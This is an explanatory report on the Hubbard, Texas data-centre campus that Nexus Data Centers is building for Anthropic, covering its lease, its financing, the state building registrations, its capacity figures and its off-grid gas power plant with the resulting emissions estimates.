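# The Nexus Data Centers campus at Hubbard, Texas, and its place in Anthropic's computing supply

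## The lease and the companies behind it

Nexus Data Centers, a Texas developer, is building a data-centre campus with its own gas-fired power plant outside Hubbard, a small city in Hill County about 70 miles south of Dallas. The tenant is Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Nexus plans four data-centre buildings and a power plant large enough to run them, on land between Highway 171 and County Road 3369, according to The Lakelander's *Commissioners approve Hubbard data center reinvestment zone* (2026). Site preparation began in November 2025.

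The campus is part of a change in how Anthropic gets its computing. AI developers have mostly bought computing from cloud companies, which own the buildings and the machines. In June 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Anthropic planned to lease and manage data centres itself. Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements in the United States, totalling over a gigawatt, and wanted Google to back the lease payments, according to the Reuters summary in The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026).

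### Who does what

Nexus is both the developer and the landlord. Judge Shane Brassell, Hill County's chief official, pointed out in KXXV's *Nexus Data Center withdraws tax break agreement* that the company had already bought the land by the time the county was discussing tax incentives. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026), from a state register used to check buildings for disabled access, lists Nexus Data Centers Hubbard LLC as owner of the first building and has "No" under whether the tenant is providing the funds. The department's entry for the second building also has "No" under that question.

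Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had won a competitive process to become the primary tenant, according to The Next Web's *A $1.3bn loan will help build a Texas data centre for Anthropic* (2026). The word "primary" leaves open the possibility of other tenants. Three weeks earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Anthropic had signed four leases, along with power-purchase agreements (long contracts to buy a plant's electricity on set terms) for the output of the on-site plant. Dunya News' *Google backs $15bn Texas AI data centre project for Anthropic* (2026) carries the Reuters account of that report. The campus has four buildings, which suggests one lease per building, though the Reuters account does not match leases to buildings. Either way, Anthropic owes both rent for the buildings and payment for the power.

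Google's position is the most complicated because it is a supplier to Anthropic and a shareholder in it, and may become a part-owner of the project that collects Anthropic's rent. With the semiconductor company Broadcom, it develops the tensor processing units (TPUs) that Anthropic plans to install. It has also agreed to guarantee some of Anthropic's rent and power payments, and in return would receive about 20% of the data-centre and power project. *Google is backstopping a $15 billion loan* (Tolomia, 2026) adds that Anthropic has arranged separate financing for the chips with Broadcom, and that Google has been buying into Anthropic since 2023.

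Most of the construction money is borrowed, about $15 billion of it from a bank group led by Morgan Stanley. Eagle Point Credit Management, a Connecticut investment firm that manages about $14 billion, is the largest investor in a riskier loan of about $1.3 billion. Eagle Point was involved long before the bank deal was reported. According to Bloomberg, it first worked for Nexus around September 2025, when the two were discussing about $150 million of debt backed by the Hubbard land.

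Transition Equity Partners, a private equity firm, invested in Nexus itself, so it gains or loses with the developer's value, whereas a lender to the campus is owed fixed repayments. The firm was founded in 2020, specialises in energy infrastructure and has offices in Chicago, New York and Abu Dhabi.

Nexus borrows to build the campus and relies on Anthropic's payments for space and power to support the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Google covers the payments within the limits of its guarantee. Lenders therefore have reason to examine Anthropic and Google at least as closely as Nexus, especially since Nexus has never finished a campus.

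### Nexus before the lease

Nexus has its headquarters in The Woodlands, a suburb north of Houston. Hubbard is its first campus, so the experience it can point to is its founders'. Nexus Data Centers' *Nexus Partners With Transition Equity Partners*, the December 2025 release that announced the equity investment, credits them with a combined record of over $155 billion of greenfield projects, meaning construction on undeveloped land. A March 2026 release from Eagle Point puts the figure at $180 billion. Neither release lists the projects or explains the extra $25 billion. Such totals can count the full value of every project that any founder worked on, so the figure is weak evidence of what Nexus can do as a company.

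The December release calls the investment "large" but gives no amount. In it, Ivan Van der Walt, the chief executive, said the money would let Nexus "lock in critical equipment". Nexus also named a new chief financial officer, Brent Wahl, in the release. Three months later, an Eagle Point executive, explaining the firm's second loan, praised Nexus for its control of scarce gas engines and for sites with direct access to natural gas. Together, the two executives' statements suggest that Nexus, a newcomer, could offer a tenant like Anthropic early access to electricity.

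The project predates any report of Anthropic's involvement. In June 2025, Nexus signed a preliminary agreement with the water-technology firm AirJoule for a campus that W.Media's *Nexus Data Centers to develop a new sustainable AI data center* (2025) describes as gas-powered, with a capacity of 600 megawatts. Eagle Point's March release still named no tenant. It described a campus of about 2,900 acres for "hyperscale" customers, which operate the largest data centres, and "NeoCloud" firms, which rent out AI computing.

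### What the Financial Times reported in March 2026

Anthropic's connection to the site became public on 27 March 2026, when the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the company had recently signed a lease for the 2,800-acre campus. Cointelegraph's *Google plans to back $5B data center for Anthropic* gives the report's main figures: about 500 megawatts of capacity by late 2026, possible growth to 7.7 gigawatts, and a first-phase cost that could exceed $5 billion. Construction was already under way with early debt from Eagle Point, and banks were competing to arrange the larger financing by mid-year. The site is near gas pipelines owned by Enterprise Products Partners, Energy Transfer and Atmos Energy, which would let it run on its own turbines.

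Parts of this are now out of date. The state's entry for the first building gives a completion date of October 2027, so 500 megawatts by the end of 2026 looks unachievable. The cost has also changed. By August, Eagle Point was describing its loan as the last part of a financing package of about $16 billion for the "first phase". The phase itself had probably grown.

Google's expected role also changed. Cointelegraph reported that Google would provide construction loans, and The Energy Mag's *Google Backs $5B Texas Data Center for Anthropic, Deepening AI Infrastructure Push* reported much the same. The Financial Times summary in Ben's Bites' *Google nears a deal to help finance Nexus Data Centers' Texas campus* mentions only help with financing. When details of the deal emerged in July, the plan was for the banks to lend the money and Google to provide a guarantee. The Energy Mag's *Nexus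 Seeks $15B for Anthropic Texas AI Data Center With Google Backstop*, which follows a CNBC report, notes that a guarantee lowers the lenders' risk without requiring Google's parent, Alphabet, to fund the full construction cost.

The central claim, that Anthropic is the tenant, has held up better. CNBC and Bloomberg both later reported it, Bloomberg citing a person familiar with the project. Anthropic and Nexus declined to comment in July, and Google and Morgan Stanley did not respond. Eleven weeks after the Financial Times report, the state's entry for the first building still listed the tenant as "Not Assigned". This is weak evidence against a lease, because the form exists to check access for disabled people and a developer with a confidential tenant has an obvious reason to leave the name off.

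The press has named Anthropic as the tenant at Hubbard, but the lease's rent, length and any options for Anthropic to renew or leave early have not been published. For comparison, Hut 8, a cryptocurrency miner moving into data centres, announced a 15-year lease in Nueces County, Texas, in May 2026, without naming the tenant. The lease is worth at least $9.8 billion, rising to $25.1 billion if the tenant takes up three five-year extensions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). That is about $650 million a year for the first 15 years and about $1 billion a year during the extensions.

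The gap matters for judging the debt. A lease that outlasts the loans gives lenders a predictable income until they are repaid. If the lease is shorter than the loans, or Anthropic can end it early, someone may have to find a new tenant for a very large and specialised site.

### What a tenant rents, and how to read the power figures

A data-centre tenant typically rents a finished building with electrical equipment, cooling, security and an agreed supply of power, and brings the chips, the servers that hold them and the network that connects them. Some landlords deliver less and leave the tenant to fit out the interior. The reports on Hubbard do not make clear where Nexus's work stops, but they do indicate that Anthropic is responsible for the chips. *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* (Dina, 2026) describes a similar arrangement elsewhere, in which the financial group Macquarie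 and the Singaporean state investor GIC pay for new American data centres, while Anthropic pays rent and covers the local electricity bill.

Such leases are usually measured by power, since electricity limits how many chips a building can run. A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, and a site's capacity is the highest rate it can sustain. A campus drawing 500 megawatts continuously for a year would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours. Cointelegraph compares 500 megawatts to the needs of 500,000 homes, which assumes an average draw of one kilowatt per home.

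Not all of that power reaches the chips. Cooling, lighting and losses in electrical equipment take a share, and engineers express the overhead as a ratio called power usage effectiveness:

power usage effectiveness = power for the whole facility ÷ power for the computing equipment

If the ratio of total power to computing power is 1.25, a facility that draws 500 megawatts has 400 megawatts for computing, while one that supplies 500 megawatts to its computers must draw 625. Press reports on data centres often give a single number without saying which of the two it is, as do the accounts of the March report. A power plant's capacity is a third measure, the amount its generators could produce if all of them ran at once. A stand-alone plant has to keep some of that capacity in reserve for repairs and breakdowns. The 1.6 gigawatts reported for the Hubbard plant is therefore not a measure of the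 power available to chips.

Nexus calls its approach "behind-the-meter" power, meaning that the customer generates electricity on its own side of the meter that measures what it takes from the public grid. The main attraction for developers is speed, because a large new grid connection can take years to obtain. Developers announced roughly 50 gigawatts of behind-the-meter data-centre capacity in 2025, according to The Energy Mag. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, has estimated that data centres could require 78 gigawatts by 2031, about 36% of demand in the state.

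Nexus also says that generating power on site frees a campus from reliance on the grid, avoids swings in grid prices and spares surrounding communities added strain. The first two claims are plausible for a site that never connects to the grid, although the owner, or a tenant whose contract passes on fuel costs, is then exposed to gas prices and plant failures. The third claim is weaker, since critics cited by The Energy Mag say on-site plants still draw on the same fuel supply, and many developers later seek a grid connection for reliability and cost.

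### The main reports and events in order

- **About September 2025:** Eagle Point begins work on a loan to Nexus, as Bloomberg reported a year later (The Next Web).
- **November 2025:** Site preparation starts, and Nexus holds a town hall in Hubbard (The Lakelander).
- **December 2025:** Nexus announces the investment by Transition Equity Partners (Nexus Data Centers).
- **10 February 2026:** Hill County's commissioners approve a reinvestment zone, a first step towards a tax agreement (The Lakelander).
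- **March 2026:** Eagle Point announces its second loan to a Nexus company (Eagle Point).
- **27 March 2026:** The Financial Times reports Anthropic's lease (Cointelegraph).
- **7 April 2026:** Judge Brassell announces that Nexus has withdrawn its tax request (The Lakelander's *Nexus pulls out of county tax abatement negotiations* (2026)).
- **11 June 2026:** The first building enters the state register (Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation), and The Information reports Anthropic's wider leasing plans (The Star).
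- **Summer 2026:** Sources describe a bridge loan of roughly $15 billion, which bonds or longer loans would replace in the fall (Octus' *Anthropic-Linked Nexus Data Centers Lining Up Roughly $15B in Bridge Financing*).
- **30 July 2026:** CNBC confirms the talks over $15 billion, as reports emerge of four leases, a 1.6-gigawatt plant and Google's guarantee (Tolomia).
- **20 August 2026:** Bloomberg's account of the $1.3 billion loan puts the whole package at about $16 billion (The Next Web).

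## The Hubbard site, its buildings and the construction schedule

Nexus calls the Hubbard campus Apex. The two buildings it has registered with the state share an address on a county road, HCR 3372. The Lakelander reported in April 2026 that residents who opposed a tax deal for the project told county commissioners they feared losing farmland and a rural way of life.

### Why the acreage varies

Published figures for the site's size range from about 2,000 to about 3,000 acres. The Lakelander gave roughly 2,000 in February 2026 and "over 2,000" in April. The Financial Times reported 2,800 in March, while Eagle Point gave 2,900 that month, as did The Next Web in August. Judge Brassell told KXXV that Nexus initially told Hill County it had bought 400 acres, then later said it had bought about 3,000.

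The smaller acreage figure may cover only the Apex campus, and the larger one all of Nexus's land near Hubbard. According to Baxtel's *Nexus*, an entry in a commercial data-centre directory, the company holds land north of Apex for a second campus called Bastion, about 1.3 miles from the first Apex building. If Apex covers about 2,000 acres, Bastion could account for the other 800 or 900.

The problem with this explanation is that Eagle Point applies the 2,900-acre figure to a single campus. Nexus could also have bought more land after it settled on the 2,000-acre description, which was in use by December 2025. "Over 2,000" is also literally true of 2,900 acres. The difference between 2,800 and 2,900 could be due to rounding. Baxtel also gives a lot size of 742 acres for the first building, which is probably the size of the parcel it stands on.

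The acreage is a poor guide to how much data centre space Anthropic has leased. The site covers 2,900 acres, or about 4.5 square miles. Each registered building has 491,378 square feet of floor space, or 11.3 acres if all of it is on one level. Four such buildings would cover about 45 acres, less than 2% of the land. The power plant and Nexus's planned rainwater ponds will take up more, but most of the site would still be open for later phases.

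### The two registered buildings

Texas requires owners to register any building project estimated to cost $50,000 or more and to send a full set of construction documents to an accessibility specialist, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *EAB at a Glance*. These registrations are the most specific public source on what Nexus is building and when.

Nexus registered the first building, HB1, with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation on 11 June 2026. The entry describes a data centre with site improvements, at an estimated cost of $400 million. Construction runs from 6 January 2026 to 29 October 2027, nearly 22 months. HDR Engineering's Dallas office is the design firm.

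The registration came a week after Hill County rescinded a moratorium on data centres (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*). The start date on the form was five months before the registration, so the two events may be unrelated.

The second building, HB2, has the same floor area and $400 million cost as HB1. It was registered with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation on 25 June 2026. The entry gives construction dates of 30 June 2026 to 5 January 2028, so Nexus expects to build HB2 in about 18 months, three and a half months faster than HB1. Crews usually work faster when they repeat a design, and some of HB1's roads and drainage may serve both buildings. The entry lists no design firm, but the identical floor area suggests that Nexus is reusing HDR's design.

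In February, Nexus told the county it planned four buildings of 400,000 square feet each. Both registered buildings are about 23% larger than that. Nexus may have enlarged the design, or the earlier figure may have been rounded.

### The missing filings for HB3 and HB4

Nexus does not appear to have registered the other two buildings by September 2026. Zabalist's *Hubbard, TX Construction Projects*, a compilation of the state's filings, listed seven projects for Hubbard that month, and HB1 and HB2 were the only Nexus buildings it named. The seven projects had a combined declared value of $802.8 million. The other five, which include a Sonic restaurant, accounted for only $2.8 million of that, too little for a third Nexus building.

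That list would not include a filing under another town's name, and Nexus could have filed since. Absence from the list is also weak evidence that work has not started, because Nexus registered HB1 five months after its stated start. Cleanview, a commercial project tracker, lists a Building 4 with the same floor area as the two registered buildings and expects it to open in 2029, but gives no basis for the date.

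### What a registration proves

A registration names the owner of a specific building and gives the building's address. The department warns on its forms, including its entry for a data centre in Claude, Texas, that false or misleading information violates the state's administrative code. The filings are therefore better evidence of ownership and planned size than a tracker's estimate.

The registrations are weaker evidence of progress. A registration does not establish that Nexus had the money, power or environmental permits to finish, and the dates are the owner's estimates. Owners are also under little pressure to file on time, since the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Fee Schedule* sets the late filing fee at $300, compared with $175 for an ordinary filing.

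The cost figure needs more care. Corada, an accessibility website, reproduces the state rule, which defines estimated construction cost as everything spent on building a project except:

- buying the site
- architectural, engineering and consulting fees
- furniture
- equipment, unless it belongs to the mechanical, electrical or plumbing systems

Servers and AI chips fall under the last exclusion, so the $400 million should not include them, though it should include cooling and wiring built into HB1. The rule does not exclude power plants by name. The plant's cost is missing because the filing covers one data-centre building and its site improvements, and the plant is a separate structure.

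Owners seem to apply this rule very differently. The table compares HB1 and HB2 with three other Texas data centres in the same register.

| Building | Floor area (sq ft) | Declared cost | Cost per sq ft | Planned construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB1, Hubbard | 491,378 | $400 million | $814 | 22 months |
| HB2, Hubbard | 491,378 | $400 million | $814 | 18 months |
| Llano Building 2, Claude | 484,954 | $292 million | $602 | 12 months |
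| THM2A, Haskell | 350,000 | $350 million | $1,000 | 27 months |
| Building 9, Abilene | 738,382 | $6.3 billion | $8,532 | 14 months |

The department's entry for Haskell shows a cost per square foot close to HB1's. The entry for Abilene shows one more than ten times higher, a gap too large for differences in construction quality to explain. Abilene's owner probably counted equipment that the other owners left out.

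HB1's figure may not cover a finished interior. For a data centre in Hutto, near Austin, the department lists the tenant's fit-out separately from the building. That entry covers $125 million of work, including the electrical busways that feed the computer cabinets, and allows eight months for it. If Nexus hands over HB1 without such equipment, a second filing could follow.

Four buildings at $400 million each would cost $1.6 billion, about a tenth of the $16 billion financing package. The rest presumably pays for the power plant, equipment not included in the filings, and borrowing costs.

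### Reconciling the capacity figures

The reported capacity of the campus ranges from 500 megawatts to 7.7 gigawatts. Much of the difference arises because the figures refer to different things at different dates.

| Date | Figure | Source | What it most likely measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and December 2025 | 600 megawatts | W.Media; Data Center Map | The whole campus, as Nexus then planned it |
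| March 2026 | About 500 megawatts | Financial Times, as summarised by Octus | The first phase |
| March 2026 | 7.7 gigawatts | Financial Times, as summarised by Octus | The campus after every possible expansion |
| July 2026 | 1.6 gigawatts | Tolomia | The most the on-site power plant could generate |
| Undated | 400 megawatts | Cleanview | One data-centre building |

Data Center Map's *Nexus Hubbard Campus* lists the 600-megawatt figure for a 2,000-acre campus proposed in December 2025. Oladimeji (2026), in *Nexus DC Files Application for Dallas Data Center Project*, still gave that figure in June 2026, after the Financial Times had reported 500 megawatts for the first phase.

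Those two numbers could describe the same project. A campus that draws 600 megawatts in total and delivers 500 to its computers would have a plausible power usage effectiveness of 1.2. It is at least as likely that Nexus meant to build 500 megawatts first and add the rest later. The accounts of the March report, including Octus's, do not make clear which explanation is correct.

The 1.6 gigawatts reported in July is the capacity of the generators, but that is far more than a 500-megawatt data centre would need, even with generous reserves. The plan had evidently grown, and the cost figures support this. In March the first phase was to cost over $5 billion for 500 megawatts, or over $10 million per megawatt. The August package of $16 billion, divided by 1.6 gigawatts, also comes to $10 million per megawatt. If the project had still been 500 megawatts, the cost per megawatt would have tripled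 in five months. The comparison is rough because the March figure uses the data centre's capacity and the August figure uses the power plant's, but a larger first phase explains the figures much better than a cost overrun does.

As an illustration, if the plant keeps a fifth of its 1.6 gigawatts of generating capacity in reserve, 1.28 gigawatts remain for the buildings. If the buildings have a power usage effectiveness of 1.25, about 1 gigawatt would reach the computers. Different assumptions would change this figure by a few hundred megawatts either way.

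This is a reason to be careful with the 400 megawatts per building that Cleanview lists for Buildings 2 and 4. Four buildings at 400 megawatts make 1.6 gigawatts, so Cleanview may have divided the plant's output by four, which would mean it assumed that all the generating capacity reached the buildings at once. AI Directory, an aggregator, lists one planned building at 175 megawatts but only 48,000 square feet, a tenth of the registered size, so that entry is either wrong or describes something else.

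The 7.7-gigawatt figure is the least well supported. Cleanview lists a 7,200-megawatt expansion at Hubbard, but this does not appear to be independent support, because adding the 500-megawatt first phase gives the same 7.7 gigawatts. The site has enough land, since the campus would need 19 or 20 buildings at 400 megawatts each, and their floors would cover less than a tenth of the 2,900 acres. Power would be much harder, because the site would need nearly five times the generating capacity now planned. Eagle Point describes the campus as having several phases, so expansion is intended, but the $16 billion package pays only for the first.

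### Could 500 megawatts be ready by the end of 2026?

HB1's registered completion date is ten months later than the target the Financial Times reported in March 2026, though Cleanview still lists a 500-megawatt first phase opening in 2026.

A phased handover could reconcile the dates. Data centres contain separate halls, and a developer can hand over the first while crews are still working on the last. The completion date on a state form may also allow for paving, landscaping and repairs that a tenant does not have to wait for. The owner of the Claude building planned to build almost the same floor area in a year, so a fast schedule is conceivable. If Nexus had matched that pace from January 2026, HB1 would be finishing about now.

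Nexus registered a schedule longer than one year. When it filed in June, it knew how the first five months had gone and still allowed another 16. A phased handover might bring some chips into use before October 2027, but it could hardly deliver the full 500 megawatts in 2026. On Cleanview's estimate, HB1 would provide less than 500 megawatts even when complete, and the campus would exceed that capacity only with HB2 in January 2028.

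The target may instead have referred to power, with generators running before the buildings were ready. Developers sometimes install generators early, and Nexus told the county in February that it already had state permits for its plant. But Baxtel's directory still listed the plant's air permit as pending in November 2026. The two statements may concern different versions of the plant, since the project grew in between. Even if 500 megawatts of generators were installed in December, Anthropic could not use them without a building for its chips.

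The most likely explanation is that the date slipped as the project grew. Nexus made its final investment decision, which commits a developer to building, only when it completed the first-phase financing in August 2026, about four months before the original date. A developer can start earthworks and order equipment before that decision, as Nexus evidently did, but finishing half a gigawatt of data centre within four months of it would be extraordinary.

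Based on the registered dates, no building is likely to be complete before late 2027. Anthropic's computing may come later because the servers must also be installed and tested, and a separate fit-out like the one at Hutto would add months. HB3 and HB4 have no registered dates. If Cleanview's 2029 estimate for Building 4 is right, Anthropic will receive the campus over roughly two years.

### Progress on the ground

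According to local reporting, the site preparation that began in November 2025 was still going on in February and April 2026, after HB1's stated start of 6 January. Site preparation can mean clearing and levelling land, so the reports do not show that a building was going up.

The trackers differ on what has happened since. In November 2026, Baxtel listed both HB1 and HB2 as under construction. Cleanview and Data Center Map list their Hubbard entries as planned. None of the three cites a site visit or satellite image for its label, and a tracker can change a project's status just because a registered start date has passed. Baxtel's picture of the campus is a rendering from Nexus.

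The financing gives some indirect evidence about the construction schedule. Eagle Point and a group of banks were willing to commit about $16 billion in August, and lenders on that scale normally send engineers to inspect a site and review its schedule. Van der Walt, Nexus's chief executive, said Eagle Point had supported the project through four financings. Jennifer Powers, who runs infrastructure credit at Eagle Point, called the speed of the investment decision, which took under a year, "a truly remarkable achievement". She was praising her own firm's deal, and her remark doesn't show how quickly the site is being built.

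HB1 was therefore probably under construction by the autumn of 2026, with HB2 at an earlier stage. Their exact progress is unclear. Dated photographs of HB1's steel frame or roof, or a revised completion date from Nexus, would be the most useful new evidence.

### Construction and permanent jobs

A Nexus representative told the county's public hearing in February 2026 that the company expected the project to create around 2,500 construction jobs over several years. The plan at that time was for smaller buildings. It is unclear whether 2,500 is the peak number of workers on site or the total hired over the whole build. If it is the total, the workforce on any given day would be much smaller.

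The representative gave no number for permanent jobs. Some would be highly technical and require employees to move to Hubbard, while local people could fill others. Data Center Map mentions "hundreds of construction and operational jobs". That total combines both kinds of job and seems inconsistent with Nexus's own construction figure.

For a different project, a $50 billion programme with the data-centre company Fluidstack, Anthropic (2025) projected about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs. It would be a mistake to use that ratio to project over 800 permanent jobs at Hubbard, because the Fluidstack estimate covers several sites in Texas and New York. Staffing also depends on how many buildings open and who runs the power plant. Nexus has not yet given a figure for permanent jobs, which matter more than construction jobs to Hubbard residents weighing the project.

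## The on-site gas power plant

Nexus has permission to build less than a third of the power plant that Anthropic is counting on. In June 2025 Texas issued an air permit for 24 gas engines totaling about 490 megawatts, according to Thomas (2026), in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, an article from the project tracker Cleanview. Nexus has also applied for a permit for up to 5.2 gigawatts of GE gas turbines, but the state had not granted it by mid-November 2026. Without some of those turbines, the plant cannot reach the 1.6 gigawatts reported in July.

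### From the pipeline to the chips

The plant's gas will arrive by pipeline. Three companies have lines near the site, but the press reports do not say which company will deliver it. A metering station at the edge of a site like this measures and filters the gas and sets its pressure. Turbines usually need higher pressure than engines, so Nexus may have to add compressors.

The 24 permitted engines come from Everllence, a German manufacturer formerly called MAN Energy Solutions. Each produces about 20 megawatts. Engines now in use at data centres range from half a megawatt to about that size, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The Everllence engines burn gas in cylinders to turn a crankshaft, as a ship's engine does, and the crankshaft drives a generator.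 A gas turbine burns gas in a continuous stream, and the hot exhaust spins a set of blades whose shaft drives the generator.

Engines start within minutes, and an operator can follow demand by switching individual units on and off. A single turbine can produce far more power than a single engine. Some plants also use the turbines' exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine. This arrangement, called combined cycle, gets more electricity from the same gas but takes longer to build. It is unclear whether Nexus plans to use it.

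Baxtel lists battery storage as part of the plant. Thousands of AI chips working on one job can start and stop calculating together, so the site's demand may rise or fall faster than an engine can adjust its fuel. On a public grid, the momentum of many large spinning generators absorbs these sudden changes. At a site with no grid connection, batteries can absorb much of the change, and they can also supply power for the short time it takes to start another engine.

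Electricity from the generators passes through transformers, which change its voltage, and switchgear, which directs it to the buildings and isolates faults. Backup batteries inside the buildings smooth the supply before it reaches the servers. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, and the cooling system uses additional electricity to remove it. Nexus plans to use some of the waste heat to run AirJoule's water-collection equipment, according to Data Center Map.

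Nexus has applied to install backup diesel generators, according to the same directory. Their number and size are unclear, but a Google campus in Texas gives a sense of how much backup an off-grid site can require. *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* describes 20 gas turbines there with a combined capacity of 933 megawatts, backed by 173 diesel generators totaling 519 megawatts. The campus also has ten diesel "black start" units to restart the plant without outside electricity after a complete shutdown.

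### Why Nexus is building its own plant

The main reason for generating power on site, as with other behind-the-meter projects, is the wait for a grid connection. w.media's *Eagle Point loan greenlights first phase of Nexus' hyperscale campus* (2026) notes that queues in Texas are lengthening. Holbrook and colleagues say that building new generation for the grid can take more than five years.

Holbrook and colleagues also argue that getting power quickly is worth almost any price. They estimate that an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion for each gigawatt of computing it supports, and that a gigawatt of computing can bring in $100 billion a year from customers who pay to use AI models. At those rates, the plant pays for itself in about 20 days. The revenue estimate is generous because it depends on the developer selling the whole gigawatt's output at today's prices. Even at a tenth of that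 revenue, though, payback would take only six months, and waiting two more years for a grid connection would cost the tenant far more than the plant.

If the Hubbard campus supports roughly a gigawatt of computing, the $5 billion rule implies that the plant accounts for a little under a third of the $16 billion financing package.

In return for speed, the developer takes on jobs that a utility would otherwise do. One is securing the machines, which can involve a six-year wait, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. Anthropic took over orders for more than 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators from OnePWR, a San Antonio firm, for $3.4 billion, or about $2 million per megawatt. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Financial Times report of the deal.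 Nexus's permit and application for Hubbard are for Everllence and GE machines, so it is not safe to assume that the Caterpillar generators are for that plant, although their capacity is close to the plant's.

Nexus may be better placed than most to get equipment. In March, Eagle Point praised it for controlling scarce gas engines, which are probably its Everllence engines. Its supply of turbines is less certain, since a permit application doesn't show that Nexus has a delivery date.

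The developer also needs crews to run and overhaul the machines, and a plan for losing its gas supply. A utility can draw on power stations elsewhere if one pipeline fails, but an off-grid campus has to rely on its own diesel tanks and any second pipeline it has arranged. The obvious case to plan for is the winter storm of February 2021, which froze gas wells and processing equipment across Texas.

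Operators have little experience running AI data centres behind the meter, on power generated on site. Holbrook and colleagues count firm orders for 75 gigawatts of equipment to power AI sites this way, but expect only about 3 gigawatts of American data-centre computing to be running on it by the end of 2026.

### Whether the campus has a grid connection

Thomas reports that Nexus told Texas regulators the plant would not be "physically interconnected with any utility". Holbrook and colleagues also describe the power generation at Anthropic's main Texas campus as off-grid.

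AIDIRECTORY's *Nexus proposes 600MW gas-powered data center campus near Hubbard, Texas* says instead that the campus would stay connected to the grid but not depend on it. This is weak evidence, because AIDIRECTORY is an aggregator that also gets the size of the buildings wrong, and it may have assumed that "behind-the-meter" implies a grid connection. The term covers sites that draw on the grid and their own plant at once, sites that only export surplus power, and sites with no grid connection. According to Nexus's statement to the regulators, Hubbard is in the last group.

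Nexus could still seek a grid connection later. According to Troutman (2026), a report on off-grid data centres, some developers have considered a small grid link for emergency backup. Holbrook and colleagues have seen off-grid projects that plan to have power 99% or 99.9% of the time, and to cut the time without power by a factor of ten once they connect. At 99%, a site would be without power for about 88 hours a year, compared with about nine hours at 99.9% and 53 minutes at 99.99%. A backup connection could be much smaller than the campus's full demand if Anthropic were willing to switch off most of its chips during an emergency.

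For now there is no sign of an application for one, so the plant has to supply its own reserves.

### How much load 1.6 gigawatts can support

A plant's rated capacity assumes standard conditions, which for gas turbines include an air temperature of 15°C (59°F). Hot air is thinner, so less of it passes through a turbine, and output typically falls by around 0.7% for each degree Celsius above the standard. On an ordinary summer afternoon in central Texas, at 38°C (100°F), a turbine would lose about 16% of its output. Large engines are much less sensitive to heat, and turbine operators can recover some of the loss by cooling the incoming air.

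The plant's reserve comes on top of that loss. Engineers call the number of machines needed to meet demand N, so "N+2" means the plant has two spares and can still carry its load with two units out of service, for example if one breaks while another is being overhauled.

The table shows a worked example. The 24 engines match Nexus's permit. The ten turbines are hypothetical, added to bring the total to 1.6 gigawatts, because the number and model that Nexus will use are not known.

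| Step | Assumption | Megawatts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Rated capacity | 24 engines of 20.4 megawatts, 10 turbines of 111 megawatts | 1,600 |
| Hot afternoon | Turbines lose 16%, engines lose nothing | 1,422 |
| Spare units | Two engines and two turbines out of service | 1,195 |
| The plant's own equipment and electrical losses | 2% | 1,171 |
| Power for computing | Power usage effectiveness of 1.25 | 937 |

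In this example, the plant can reliably supply about 1.2 gigawatts to the buildings, including a little over 0.9 for the computers. It could produce more on a cool day with every unit running. But without a grid to make up shortfalls, Anthropic can run without interruption only as many chips as the plant can power on a hot afternoon with some units out of service.

The size of each machine also affects how much power is left for computing after a failure. If Nexus used five 222-megawatt turbines instead of ten 111-megawatt ones, losing two would remove twice as much power and leave only about 790 megawatts for computing. Smaller units need less spare capacity, which is one reason off-grid developers buy so many engines.

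Anthropic could also run more chips on the same plant by accepting some interruptions. It might pause training on the few hot afternoons when generators are down, while keeping its customer services running. This could free up a couple of hundred megawatts, because the spare generators would power chips for most of the year instead of standing idle.

### Gas use and carbon dioxide

A plant's fuel use depends on its heat rate, the gas energy it burns to make one kilowatt-hour of electricity. A lower heat rate means a more efficient plant. In the US, gas energy is measured in British thermal units (Btu), and the gas trade uses millions of Btu.

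For a steady 500 megawatts at the generators and an assumed heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour:

500,000 kilowatts × 24 hours × 9,000 Btu = 108,000 million Btu a day

That is roughly 100 million cubic feet of gas a day. Burning a million Btu of natural gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so burning gas at this rate for a year would release about 2.1 million tonnes.

Varying the heat rate changes the result considerably:

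| Heat rate (Btu per kilowatt-hour) | Type of plant it roughly fits | Gas per day (million Btu) | Carbon dioxide per year (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | Modern combined cycle | 78,000 | 1.5 |
| 8,000 | Large gas engines | 96,000 | 1.9 |
| 9,000 | A mix of engines and turbines | 108,000 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | Turbines without heat recovery | 120,000 | 2.3 |

These figures leave out methane that leaks from wells and pipelines, and the fuel for testing and running diesel generators. They are also based on constant demand, which overstates a real site's use if 500 megawatts is its maximum.

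At a heat rate of 9,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, the plant would emit about 1,050 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. *How AI is powered* (2026), a study of Anthropic's contracted sites by the Better Data Center Project, which tracks data-centre pollution, estimates an average of 1,033 to 1,076 pounds per megawatt-hour for the company's power. The match gives some support to the plant's figure, but it is partly a coincidence because the average also includes coal and nuclear power from the grid.

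The study is more useful for judging the type of plant. Better Data Center Project finds that about 2.5 gigawatts of Anthropic's contracted power will come from on-site gas, 80% of it from engines and turbines without heat recovery. Hubbard must make up much of that total. If the study counts Hubbard's full 1.6 gigawatts, at least 1.1 gigawatts of that lacks heat recovery, even if all the gas power at the other sites does too. A heat rate between 8,000 and 10,000 therefore looks more likely than 6,500.

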